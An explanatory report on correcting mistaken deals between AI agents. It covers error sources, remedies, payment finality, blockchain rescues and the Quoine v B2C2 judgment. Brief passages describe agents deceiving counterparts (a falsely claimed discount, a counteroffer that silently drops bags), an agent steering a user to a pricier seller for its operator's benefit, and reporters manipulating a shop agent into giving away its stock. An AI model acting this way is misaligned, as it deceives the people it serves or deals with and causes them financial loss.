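# Correcting and undoing mistaken deals between AI agents

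## What can go wrong when two automated agents make a deal

An automated deal is a sale, trade or contract that a software agent makes for a person or firm, called its principal. The agent is a program that negotiates, buys, sells or pays without a person approving each step. Stock exchanges and warehouses have used simple agents for decades, most of which follow fixed rules. Newer agents run on large language models, take instructions in ordinary language and work out the steps themselves.

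Some of these deals rest on an error, a misread instruction or a deception, and by the time a person notices, the agents may have moved the money and resold the goods. There is no settled answer to what should happen next. Some people argue that a completed deal should stand whatever caused it. Contract law undoes some mistaken deals but not others, depending largely on what each side knew. Exchanges cancel trades by formula, card networks refund the customer, and some designers prefer to hold the money until the risk of error has passed. Most of these approaches were designed for human shoppers or fixed-rule trading programs, and few for deals between two language-model agents.

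Agents that complete purchases for consumers are new and still handle very little money. Stripe, a payment processor, recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday of 2026, as Landymore reported in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026); over the same days a year earlier, it processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the network of a fraud-prevention firm, puts agent orders that week at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. It also provides the best evidence on what these agents deal with on the selling side. In the week of November 23, 80% of agent orders went through a shop's ordinary web pages, where the agent fills in the forms as a shopper would, and 20% went through a protocol, a standard interface that gives the agent access to the shop's checkout. Neither route needs a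 selling agent, so most deployed cases still have an agent on one side only. Even buying agents face restrictions. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment tool that requires a security check for every purchase, and Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform at all, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026). More than half of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trust it with the transaction, as Wahba reported in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026). Deals with an agent on each side are closer in business purchasing, where agents already negotiate supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT* also announced a trial of agents that deal with customers for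 a seller.

### The sensor sale

Suppose a manufacturer sells industrial sensors at $48 each, but its agent offers 1,000 of them at $4.80 each. A buyer's agent accepts, pays $4,800, and within a minute resells 400 of the sensors to a third firm's agent at $40 each. The manufacturer has received $43,200 less than it intended. The buyer has received $16,000 for sensors that cost it $1,920, and it still has 600 to use or sell. The third firm got a modest discount and had no particular reason to question the price.

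These figures don't show how the $4.80 came about. It could have entered at almost any stage of the deal, and under most rules any claim the manufacturer has depends on which stage it was.

### From instruction to resale

The simplest error is a wrong input in the instructions that start a deal. An employee may type the wrong price into the price list, or a data feed may deliver a figure with the decimal point one place off. The agent then does what its principal told it to do, so an inspection of the software would find nothing wrong.

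An instruction can also be correct but incomplete. Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that the law has long dealt with this problem in human agents. Nobody can list every condition in advance, so the law gives a human agent implied authority to do whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to need. For example, a person told to send a document by overnight mail may choose the courier. Software has to fill the same gaps. In one of the real cases Riedl and Desai mention, a shopping bot bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. Whether that was an error is debatable, because in a shortage an agent has to weigh a high price against coming back without a staple food, and the instruction may not specify which its principal would prefer.

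When an agent makes an offer, a malfunction can turn a correct input into a wrong price. For example, the price list shows $48 but the selling agent writes $4.80. Riedl and Desai's other real case is roughly similar, in that an airline's chatbot authorised a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. Language models also fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks and respond differently to small changes in wording, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study for the Australian government. They also stress that a firm can run many copies of an agent from one specification, so one flaw appears in all of them at once. Fifty copies of the manufacturer's agent could quote $4.80 to fifty buyers in the same second.

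When one agent accepts another's offer, the two may read a term differently. For example, the manufacturer might also sell a protective cap for the sensor at $4.80, under the same part number that the buyer's system uses for the sensor itself. The selling agent then offers caps, and the buying agent accepts the offer as one for sensors. Each has acted correctly according to its own records, but the two firms may have no agreement to enforce or undo.

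An agent's lack of authority also starts to matter at acceptance, because from then on an outsider is relying on the deal. The manufacturer might have told its agent never to sell below $45, or the buyer might have wanted 200 sensors, not 1,000. Authority can also go out of date. If $4.80 was a clearance price that ended at midnight, an agent still working from yesterday's instructions is relying on a permission its principal has withdrawn. Agents that create other agents make this worse, because each new agent needs a correctly limited share of the first one's authority, and somebody has to keep track of it afterwards.

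If a principal allows a human agent $100 for a courier and the agent spends $150, the law may require the agent to pay the extra $50, Riedl and Desai explain. A software agent has no money, so the $50 has to come from the principal, the other side or the firm that supplied the agent. The other side usually cannot see the agent's spending limit. A mandate is a recorded instruction that states what an agent may buy or agree to and within what limits, and it can make the limit visible to the other side. Rules of attribution determine who is treated as having acted when the agent acts.

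One side can deceive the other at any point before the deal closes. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded an AI agent running a shop in their newsroom to give away its entire stock, including a games console and a live fish. *Your AI agent has a wallet* (Wagman, 2026) imagines a milder case between two agents, in which an airline's agent makes a counteroffer that leaves out the checked bags without saying so, and the traveller's agent accepts it. In the sensor sale, the buyer's agent might have obtained the $4.80 price by falsely claiming that the two firms had agreed on a discount. The buyer would then have a much weaker case for keeping the sensors than if the same price had come from the typing error.

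An agent's operator, the firm that runs it, can also mislead the user. Riedl and Desai describe an agent that finds an item for $425 from one seller and $450 from another, and buys the more expensive one because the operator has an arrangement with that seller. The user never learns of the lower price. The seller may have done nothing wrong, so the deception is a poor reason to undo the sale and a better reason for a claim against the operator.

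Between acceptance and payment, a deal usually passes through a third party's platform, which can fail even when both agents work properly. A marketplace might show the previous day's price, execute an order twice, or deliver the seller's withdrawal of an offer a second after the buyer has accepted it. Payment systems designed for machines increase the scale of such failures. According to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026), Mastercard launched a service for payments between agents in June 2026 and expects these payments to be very fast, small and numerous. A nine-cent overcharge is not worth anyone's time, but a million of them come to $90,000, and no single payment would look odd to a person checking it.

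Often nobody looks at what the agents have done until delivery. Wagman's traveller gets nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment was authorised and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered, so the traveller has little to dispute. With physical goods, the wait for delivery can leave time to catch a mistake. Sensors take days to ship, and a manufacturer that notices in time can keep them in the warehouse. Agents that trade data, computing time or digital tokens can pay and deliver in the same instant.

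Even without a new error, a resale brings in people who had no part in the original one. The third firm paid a plausible price to a seller with an apparently good claim to the goods, and may already have promised the 400 sensors to a customer. Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can spread through a system of agents faster than a human can intervene, and the one-minute resale is a small example. They add that finding the fault may require reconstructing a chain of actions, and that some bad outcomes have no single faulty step. The sensor sale could easily combine a typing error by the manufacturer with a decision by the buyer's agent to order 1,000 only because the price was absurd. Experiments have begun to measure how often agents err or fall for manipulation, but those rates don't establish which happened in a given deal.

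### Ways to respond

The quickest response is to stop further deals with a kill switch, a control that halts an automated system and cancels its open orders. This would keep the manufacturer's agent from selling a second thousand sensors at $4.80, but it would not undo the sale of the first thousand.

The marketplace operator can cancel a completed trade by declaring that it will be treated as if it had never happened, under rules that both sides accepted when they joined. This can be quick, because the operator does not need to find out who was at fault. The resale complicates cancelling. If the marketplace cancels only the first sale, the buyer still owes the third firm 400 sensors but no longer has any. Replacements at $48 each would cost the buyer $19,200, more than the $16,000 it received. If the marketplace cancels both sales, the third firm loses its purchase over an error it had no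 part in. The marketplace can cancel both only if the resale took place under its rules.

Adjusting the price would keep the trade in place. At $48, the buyer would owe a further $43,200, and the resale could stand. But the buyer would own 600 sensors at a price its agent never accepted, and might not want them. A price between $4.80 and $48 would split the loss.

Rescission legally undoes a contract. It returns both parties to where they stood before through restitution, in which each gives back what it received. Unlike a marketplace's cancellation, it needs a legal ground. A common one is unilateral mistake, an error by one party that can justify rescission if the other party knew of it. Rescission also tends to come after the goods have changed hands. The buyer can return 600 sensors but not the 400 it has sold. It would have to hand over the value of those 400, which could mean the $16,000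 it received for them or the $19,200 the manufacturer would have charged.

A refund by an intermediary reverses the payment but doesn't change the contract. The familiar form is the chargeback, a card payment reversed through the card network after the customer disputes it. Under a June 2026 arrangement between Visa and OpenAI, Visa handles fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds for purchases by agents, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). A refund helps only the side that paid. It would help a buyer whose agent had paid $480 for a $48 sensor. But the manufacturer charged too little, so refunding the buyer's $4,800 would not help it unless the buyer also returned the sensors.

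The last possibility is to leave the deal in place and compensate whoever lost by it. The money might come from the party at fault, the agent's supplier, an insurer, or a bond, which is money that someone locks up in advance to pay for harm an agent may cause. The third firm keeps its sensors and doesn't need to know about the problem. But someone has to pay, and at present that person or company is hard to find. Wagman lists five parties who might bear the loss: a user whose instruction was vague, the company behind the model that misunderstood it, a merchant whose agent outmaneuvered the buyer's, the platform that ranked the options, and the firm that processed the payment. She writes that no rule decides which of them should bear it. Kahn's *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (2026) quotes Courtney Robinson of the open-finance company Akoya, who told a panel much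 the same in June: "Liability is wide open right now and being negotiated company to company."

The table applies the responses to the sensor sale. It compares each firm's resulting position with its position before the deal, assuming a sensor is worth $48 and ignoring shipping and legal costs.

| Response | Manufacturer | Buyer | Third firm | Outside payer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deal stands, with or without a halt to further deals | −$43,200 | +$40,000 | +$3,200 | – |
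| Marketplace cancels both sales | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Marketplace cancels the first sale only | 0 | −$3,200 | +$3,200 | – |
| Price adjusted to $48, resale stands | 0 | −$3,200 | +$3,200 | – |
| Rescission, buyer hands over the $16,000 from the resale | −$3,200 | 0 | +$3,200 | – |
| Full compensation from a supplier, insurer or bond | 0 | +$40,000 | +$3,200 | −$43,200 |

If the buyer knew that the price was wrong, few people would object to taking back $40,000 of the $43,200 from it. The other $3,200, which is the third firm's discount on 400 sensors, is harder to deal with. Unless somebody takes it back, one of the other two firms has to bear it, possibly a buyer whose agent had no means of spotting the error. This amount grows with every sensor resold before anyone intervenes. The figures also depend on treating $48, the manufacturer's list price, as the true value. A buyer could fairly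 answer that its agent would have ordered fifty sensors, or none, at that price.

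## The case for letting completed deals stand

Under the simplest rule, the manufacturer in the sensor sale has lost $43,200 and nobody owes it anything. Most people who defend the rule admit that this is harsh for a typing error, but they argue that the rule makes everyone else's deals cheaper and safer.

Finality is the point after which a payment or trade can no longer be reversed. The people who defend it make different claims. The narrow claim is that once the money has arrived, the payer cannot pull it back through the payment system. The recipient may still legally owe the same sum, and a court can order them to pay it. Some people also claim, under the slogan "code is law", that no debt remains, because whatever a program let someone do was permitted. Most of the practical arguments for finality support only the narrow claim.

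### Reasons for finality

If a buyer can take back a payment after delivery, the seller is taking a risk and needs to know something about the buyer, but two agents that deal with each other for one second can learn little about each other. With a final payment, the seller only has to check that the money arrived. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) bases its design on this point. Xu argues that courts and reputations discipline people, but nobody can shame or jail software, so deals between agents have to be self-enforcing. Conventional finance depends on finality too. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) lists it alongside standard terms, risk controls and records as something that lets people trust financial obligations at scale. Finality also protects later buyers, so the third firm can promise its 400 sensors to a customer without investigating how the buyer's agent got them.

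When payments are very small, letting the occasional buyer lose one is cheaper than investigating disputes. Xu expects agents to pay $0.001 for one answer from a model and $0.00001 for one database record. If looking into a disputed payment takes $5 of somebody's time, investigating a $0.001 payment costs 5,000 times the amount at stake. Even if buyers dispute only one payment in 10,000, that adds an average of $0.0005 to each payment, or half the price. Card processors also charge a minimum of about $0.30 plus a percentage, far more than either of Xu's prices. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) add in *SoK* that card networks authorise every payment separately, which is a poor fit for an agent making many small payments.

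None of this applies to a $43,200 sale, where even a $5,000 investigation could be worthwhile. The argument is also weaker than it seems for tiny payments, because one fault can produce a million of them, as with the nine-cent overcharges. Letting them stand saves the cost of examining each one, but a refund rule that worked in bulk could save most of that cost too.

Another argument is that finality gives whoever deploys an agent a reason to test it. The manufacturer could have caught its own error with a check that rejects any price under $45, and nobody else in the deal could have added that check. If the manufacturer could undo bad sales afterwards, it would have less reason to add one. It could also keep the money when its agent charged too much and the customer didn't notice, yet call the sale a mistake when its agent charged too little.

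This is probably the best argument for finality between firms, but if every mistake stands, the other side profits from finding mistakes. A firm might do well to build an agent that only looks for misplaced decimal points, and its spending on that search would only shift losses from one party to another. The argument is even weaker for consumers. A traveller who uses an agent built by a large company cannot realistically test it, and the company that can test it doesn't bear the loss unless some other rule makes it pay.

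Patrick McKenzie, who writes about payment systems, thinks the argument about strangers gets the history backwards. He recalls in *Finality does not exist in payments* that in the late 1990s people doubted whether anyone could safely pay over the internet. Credit cards did much to settle the question because buyers could reverse their payments. He argues that no payment is completely final, but that people can predict how likely a reversal is from the payment system's published rules. Governments can override even the strictest rules, as US authorities did in 2022 when they recovered part of the bitcoin stolen in a theft six years earlier.

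Bank wires are among the most final payments in ordinary use, but banks do reverse them. An employee of the sending bank phones the receiving bank, admits the error, and promises in writing to cover any loss if the reversal turns out to be improper. Bankers call this promise a "hold harmless", and according to McKenzie, the conversation often takes minutes.

A defender of finality can accept most of this. Merchants pay for the card networks' guarantee through their fees, and McKenzie himself notes that wires are worth a person's attention while most payments are not. The disagreement is then about which deals can bear the cost of a reversal procedure, which is clearly affordable for a bulk order of sensors but not for a database lookup.

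### A payment with no way back

The x402 protocol applies the narrow kind of finality. This open standard lets software request something on the web and pay for it in the same request, and is named after 402, the web's error code for "payment required". It began at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, and a foundation with forty founding members has run it since April 2026. Coinbase reports that its own x402 service has processed more than 100 million transactions.

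Suppose an agent asks a server for a weather report. The server replies with a price and an address to pay. The agent signs an authorisation that fixes the amount, the recipient, the network and an expiry time, and repeats its request with the signature attached. A service called a facilitator, which handles the blockchain for both sides, checks the signature and submits the transfer. The money is usually USDC, a token worth one dollar, and it arrives in about a second. x402's *Exact* defines the "exact" scheme, in which the seller advertises one amount and the buyer signs for precisely that amount.

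The payment is irreversible because the buyer's signature authorises one transfer out of the buyer's account and gives the buyer no power over the seller's. The x402 FAQ describes the "exact" scheme as a push payment. The seller can choose whether to refund the buyer, which takes a new transfer. The FAQ leaves escrow to a possible later version.

Coinbase acknowledges that while sellers no longer face fraudulent reversals, buyers have to be careful whom they pay, and it advises buyers to set spending limits. Its catalogue of x402 services offers little guidance, since a listing shows only that somebody has paid the service at least once. The agent's signature on a payment stops a dishonest seller from changing $0.001 to $1, but it doesn't protect a buyer whose agent misread its instructions, because a signature on the wrong purchase is just as valid. An agent can also pay twice for one item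 if it signs a new payment while the first is still pending.

Sellers can lose money too. If the manufacturer sold data through x402 and set the price too low by misplacing a decimal point, buyers would sign for the posted price and the manufacturer could not collect the difference. Coinbase also withdrew its server support for another x402 scheme, which settles payments in batches, because it could accept a buyer's payment without paying the seller. Small payments are also less profitable than Xu's figures suggest. After the first 1,000 payments each month, Coinbase charges $0.001 per payment, so a seller that charges $0.001 for an answer earns nothing. Payments of $0.00001 would have to be grouped, at least on Coinbase's service.

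Xu argues that a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and moves assets by fixed rules, can be the agreement, the escrow agent and the court at once. In Xu's example, one agent hires another to run a computation and deposits the fee in the contract. The second agent does the work and submits a cryptographic proof that it did. The contract checks the proof and releases the fee. The agents don't have to trust each other, but they do have to trust the code and the blockchain that runs it.

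This works well for a computation, because a program can check the proof. But a program can't open a box to see whether it contains sensors or protective caps, so somebody has to report the contents to the contract, and both agents have to trust that person or system.

A deeper problem with the comparison to a court is that Xu's contract tests only whether the agreed condition was met. A court hearing a claim of mistake has to ask whether the two sides ever agreed on that condition and what each of them knew, and the contract holds no information about either. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that the ability to pay by blockchain does not ensure that the payment matches what the principal wanted or what the seller delivered. Xu's argument also assumes that there is nobody to sue. That may become true of some future agents, but the manufacturer and the buyer in the sensor sale are ordinary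 firms that can be sued. Gong, who also sees a role for blockchain payments, keeps a human or institution as the legal principal.

### The DAO and the fork that reversed it

Smart contracts have been in use long enough to show how people respond when code permits a result that almost nobody wanted. Someone who exploits a flaw in a contract takes money through steps that the program allows, so anyone who believes that code is law should let the result stand. These exploits differ from a mistaken sale between two honest agents and involve far larger sums, but they show whether communities founded on the principle that transactions are final keep to it under pressure.

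The DAO was an investment fund run by a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. In the spring of 2016 it raised about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, worth around $150 million. Its published terms gave the code priority over any description of it in ordinary language. On June 17 somebody exploited a flaw in the code to move about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million, into an account they controlled. Someone claiming to be the attacker soon argued in an open letter that the terms allowed the transfer.

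The fund's rules delayed any withdrawal from that account for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's developers time to respond. They proposed a hard fork, a change to a blockchain's rules that takes effect for those who install the new software. The fork would move the fund's ether, including the attacker's share, to a new contract from which investors could withdraw it. Holders of ether voted in an online poll, weighted by their holdings. More than 85% of the votes favoured the fork, though the voters held only about 5% of all ether. The poll was not binding, but most of the people who ran the network's computers installed the software. The fork took effect on July 20, 33 days after the attack, and investors could recover essentially everything the attacker had taken.

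A minority refused to install the update. They kept the old ledger running under the name Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the money. They worried more about later cases than this one. If a majority can edit the ledger for sympathetic victims, it can also edit it for a government, or for a few large holders who regret a trade. Anyone who receives a payment would then have to consider who might object to it.

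This was a reasonable fear, but later events mostly went against the minority. Most users and developers stayed with the edited ledger, so the rescue evidently did not stop them from relying on it. Ethereum Classic's supporters were sincerely committed to finality, but too few people ran the network to guarantee it. It had much less computing power to protect it, and in August 2020 attackers reversed thousands of its blocks and spent some coins twice.

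Ethereum did not go on to rescue everyone after that one rescue. In November 2017 a user, apparently by accident, disabled code that many wallets made by the company Parity depended on. This locked up more than 500,000 ether, worth over $150 million at the time. Nobody had taken the money, and no later owner stood to lose from a repair. Even so, 55% of the votes in an April 2018 poll went against restoring access, and the ether stayed locked.

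### Mango Markets: a trade or a fraud?

Mango Markets was a lending and trading platform that ran on smart contracts. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg inflated the value of the platform's token, borrowed against it, and took about $110 million of other users' money. He called this a "successful and legal trading strategy", according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*.

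Within about four days, Mango's token holders had voted for a settlement that let Eisenberg keep the rest of the money if he returned roughly $67 million, and they promised not to pursue criminal charges. That promise did not bind prosecutors, and in 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. The following year Judge Arun Subramanian threw out the commodities convictions because he found that the government had brought the case in the wrong district. He also acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud.

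The judge acquitted Eisenberg because the evidence did not show that he had misrepresented anything to anyone. The judge found no evidence that Mango required users to promise repayment. The platform had no terms of service, and he wrote that its "borrow" button could just as well have had a different label. Eisenberg had not lied about his collateral either, since the platform measured the collateral's value automatically.

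Prosecutors appealed, arguing in a December 22, 2025 filing that the word "borrow" already conveys an intent to repay. They also pointed to Mango's user guide, which told borrowers to pay interest and to keep a measure of their account's health above zero until they had repaid. They argued that it made no difference that a program had made the loan, because banks also use software to approve loans. In their view, people controlled Mango's program just as they control banks' software, and had paused or changed it once they learned of Eisenberg's scheme. The appeal still appears to be undecided as of early December 2026.

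The acquittal is a narrow victory for supporters of "code is law". Much of the judge's reasoning would not have applied if written terms had required repayment. The case was also criminal, so prosecutors had to prove deception beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claim to recover money can succeed with less proof. Before the ruling, Eisenberg had returned more than half of the money under a deal his victims negotiated, so the original trade did not stand in full.

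### Freezes on Sui and Arbitrum

On May 22, 2025, an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, the largest exchange on the Sui blockchain. The attacker moved about $60 million of it to Ethereum, beyond Sui's control. The other $162 million stayed on Sui because its validators, the operators whose computers confirm transactions, began ignoring all transactions from the attacker's accounts within hours.

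A freeze of this kind cannot return money, since only the attacker's key could authorise a transfer. Cetus therefore asked for a software change that would allow a transfer without it. Validators voted in proportion to the tokens they and their customers had locked up, and validators representing 90.9% of those tokens had backed the change when voting ended on May 29, a week after the attack. Cetus reopened on June 8, after filling part of the gap from its own reserves and a loan from the Sui Foundation, which supports the network. Its pools held between 85% and 99% of their original funds, and Cetus promised compensation for the rest in its own tokens. Critics objected that if about a hundred operators can agree to ignore an account, its owner is not much safer than a bank customer.

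The largest freeze so far followed the theft of about $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance on October 29, 2026. Thieves emptied its wallets on ten blockchains, most of them within about 20 minutes, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). No one could argue that a contract had permitted the theft, but the response shows how far the power to interfere with completed transfers now extends. Tether and Circle issue tokens worth one dollar each and can block any account that holds them. Tether froze $971 million 37 minutes after the main sweep, and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later. Chowdhary (2026) reported in *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* that the total frozen passed $2.3 billion within an hour of the alarm. The thieves also held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer that could freeze them.

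Some of the stolen money was on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. Its Security Council, an elected group with emergency powers, acted about four hours after the theft began. According to the Taiwanese news report *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (蕃新聞, 2026), the council changed a contract that connects Arbitrum to Ethereum, moved 8,426 ether and about 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's own token, out of the accounts linked to the theft, and then changed the contract back. In *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, Brooks (2026) put the value at $30 million and questioned how decentralised a network can be if a council holds such powers.

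Returning the money takes far longer than freezing it did, because only a vote of ARB holders can release it. Binance asked for that vote on November 5 and expected the process to take about 49 days, including a week of discussion, a week for a preliminary vote, two weeks for a binding one and about 18 days before the decision takes effect. The vote has since passed its quorum of 150 million ARB, with 160.6 million in favour, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026).

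Binance has also offered to cover any losses, without a cap, that the council's members, the Arbitrum Foundation and the network's developer suffer if somebody later challenges the transfer. This is similar to the "hold harmless" that McKenzie describes between banks, but Arbitrum needs seven weeks for what banks do with a phone call. By Binance's count, everyone involved has frozen more than $3 billion, a little under half of what the thieves took. Binance has gone to court for the rest, and DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto* reports that the company says it has a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion from Abu Dhabi.

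### Whether the rescues were exceptional

Defenders of finality can reply that these rescues were exceptions for people who had lost a fortune, and that everyone else still lives with finality and should plan for it. The table lists the main cases, along with a smaller one that DL News also reported, in which Gnosis Chain forked to recover $9 million lost in an attack on Balancer, a trading platform that operated on several blockchains.

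| Case | Taken or locked | Who intervened | Recovered | Time from loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The DAO, 2016 | $50 million | Ethereum's users, by a fork | Essentially all | 33 days |
| Parity, 2017 | $150 million | Nobody, after a vote against | Nothing | – |
| Mango Markets, 2022 | $110 million | Token holders, by a settlement | $67 million | About 4 days |
| Cetus, 2025 | $223 million | Sui's validators, by a freeze and a vote | $162 million | 7 days to the vote |
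| Balancer on Gnosis Chain, 2025 | $9 million | Gnosis Chain, by a fork | $9 million | About 7 weeks |
| Binance funds on Arbitrum, 2026 | $30 million | Security Council, by emergency powers | Frozen, not yet returned | 4 hours to the freeze |

The record supports them on size. The smallest recovery in the table is about 200 times the manufacturer's loss, and none of these networks changed its rules over one firm's bad sale. People who make smaller mistakes depend on the goodwill of whoever received the money. In September 2023, a software error led Paxos, a payments company, to pay a fee of about $500,000 on a bitcoin transfer worth about $2,000. The mining company that collected the fee returned it within a week, but the Bitcoin network's rules did not require it to.

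Size is only part of the explanation. Parity's users lost three times as much as The DAO's investors and recovered nothing. The bitcoin and ether that Binance's thieves kept were worth several times all the recoveries in the table combined. In the successful rescues, somebody could usually intervene while the money was still within reach. Mango's token holders had no such power over what Eisenberg had taken, so they had to bargain for it. A fork could have recovered Parity's money at any time, but the voters refused. Parity is also the only case in the table that began with an apparent accident, which makes it the closest to a mistaken deal between agents. One vote is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to expect a blockchain community to undo an honest mistake more readily than a theft.

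The claim that rescues are exceptional has become harder to defend. In 2016 a rescue took a month and split the network in two. By 2026, two companies could freeze $1.8 billion in 40 minutes with a power that they already used regularly against stolen funds. The same power covers most x402 payments, because buyers mostly pay in USDC, which Circle can freeze. The buyer cannot reverse an "exact" payment, but Circle can stop the seller from spending it. Coinbase settles x402 payments on networks including Arbitrum, whose Security Council has shown that it can move assets without the holder's consent.

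If rescues mostly go to people with large losses, that is a fair objection to leaving rescues to votes and emergency councils, but it doesn't show that small losses should stand. Small losses could instead have a cheap, routine procedure of their own. That procedure would have to be faster than any used in these cases. The buyer's agent resold 400 sensors within a minute, and Tether took 37 minutes to freeze funds after the largest theft in the industry's history.

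## What courts do with mistakes made by trading programs

The law of mistake depends largely on what the other party knew, so it works best when a person accepted the offer. When two programs trade at midnight, nobody on either side knows of the deal until morning. In the leading judgment on this problem, *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal split four to one in a case about two fairly simple trading programs.

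### Why the other party's knowledge matters

*I, Contract* (Giancaspro, 2022) describes an earlier Singapore case in which a retailer's website offered laser printers worth $3,854 for $66. The buyers noticed the error and ordered 1,606 printers. The courts treated this as a unilateral mistake and refused to hold the retailer to the sale.

Judges normally decide what two parties agreed from what they said and did, and ignore what either privately meant. Otherwise anyone could get out of a bad deal by claiming to have meant something else. But a buyer who knew that a website's $66 price was an error was not misled by it, and so has no fair claim to that price.

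Singapore has two versions of the rule. The common-law version applies if one party made a mistake about a term of the contract and the other actually knew, or deliberately avoided finding out. The contract is then void, as if it had never existed. The other version comes from equity, a more flexible set of rules that courts developed to prevent unfair results. It applies if a reasonable person would have known of the mistake, even if the other party didn't, but the other party must also have acted unconscionably. The contract is then voidable, so it stands until the mistaken party has it set aside, and a court may refuse to do that if an innocent person has since bought the goods. English courts doubt that they have this equitable power.

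The common-law version is also strict about what counts as a term. In an English case from 2008, an employee of the oil company Statoil settled a claim for a ship's delay using the wrong date for when the ship had finished unloading. The other side's employee noticed the mistake and said nothing. The court upheld the settlement because the unloading date was the reason for the figure, not a term of the agreement.

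### A price 250 times the market rate

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and kept it supplied with orders, a job called market making, through a program that copied prices from other exchanges. On April 13, 2017, its staff changed some passwords and forgot to update the program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders. No alert went out because alerts were turned off. Quoine estimated that it normally did about 98% of the market making on the platform, so the list of open orders slowly emptied over the next six days.

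Two customers had borrowed ether from Quoine. On April 19, Quoine's software compared their debts with the few orders left, calculated that their collateral no longer covered the loans, and bought ether for them at the best price available.

The seller was B2C2, a trading firm. Its program normally worked out prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange and could not run if there were no orders, so its director, Maxime Boonen, had written in a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, instead of the roughly 12 bitcoin it would have received at the market rate. One of the customers had only 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but Quoine's software did not check for this and sold about 3,000 bitcoin on the customer's behalf.

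At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took the bitcoin back from B2C2's account. By then B2C2's program had sold almost a third of it on nine other exchanges. B2C2 sued Quoine for breach of contract.

Under Quoine's terms, an order was "irreversible" once the platform had filled it. Quoine relied on a risk statement, posted on its website a month before the trades, that let it cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The judges held that this statement never became part of the contract because Quoine hadn't told users that their terms had changed. The majority added that even if it had, it would have covered only prices that Quoine's system had calculated wrongly, not any trade that Quoine found unreasonable. A marketplace that wants the power to cancel such trades has to write it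 into its rules beforehand, as stock exchanges do.

### The majority's test

Quoine's remaining defence was mistake. It asked the judges to imagine the two sides meeting on a trading floor just before the trades, and argued that B2C2 would obviously have seen that something was wrong. The majority called this "wholly artificial", because both sides had chosen to trade without any such meeting. But the majority also had to answer two academic critics, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, who argued that if only knowledge at the moment of the trade counts, anyone who trades through a program is immune from the law of mistake.

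The majority looked at what the programmer knew. Both programs were deterministic, so the same input always gave the same output, and the reason for any output lay in what a person had written earlier. The relevant period runs from the programming until the programs make the contract. If someone running the program learns of a mistake during that time and leaves the program running to profit from it, that knowledge counts too, but anything they learn after the contract is made does not.

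The judges then considered what the programmer, Boonen, knew and intended. Quoine had to show that he wrote the fallback price knowing that such an offer "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake", and that he was acting to take advantage of it. In equity, it would be enough to show that he ought to have known this and that there was unconscionable conduct. Quoine did not have to show that he foresaw the particular mistake.

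Quoine could not show this. The trial judge had accepted that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep his program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen thought a trade at that price was unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might happen. His morning email came too late to count, and the majority thought it suggested he was innocent, since someone who had planned to exploit a breakdown would be unlikely to report it.

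The majority also held that there was no mistake about a term. Both programs had quoted and accepted prices as designed. The customers had wrongly assumed that Quoine's platform would work, which was a mistake about the circumstances, like Statoil's mistake about the unloading date. B2C2 was therefore entitled to the proceeds in money, not bitcoin. The trial judge had declined to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin itself because its price had risen so much since the trades.

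The words "only ever" are the hardest part of this test to satisfy. A programmer who can point to one other plausible reason for a trade has a good defence, even if no trade has ever happened for that reason. A programmer who never considered how a strange price might be accepted also fares better under the test than one who thought it through. The "ought to have known" standard reduces this problem, but only in places that recognise the equitable rule.

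### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, agreed with the majority on most points, including that the customers had made no mistake about a term. But he would have set the trades aside in equity. He asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would at once have seen a fundamental error. He thought they would have, because the price was 250 times the market rate and nothing unusual was happening on other exchanges, and Boonen had said so himself in his email.

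Mance added the conditions that the error be easy to reverse without harming the other side and that no innocent third party have acquired rights in the meantime. He pointed out that the same thing could have happened if a mouse had eaten through a cable. He thought Quoine's carelessness counted against it, but not enough to justify a windfall of perhaps millions of dollars for the other side.

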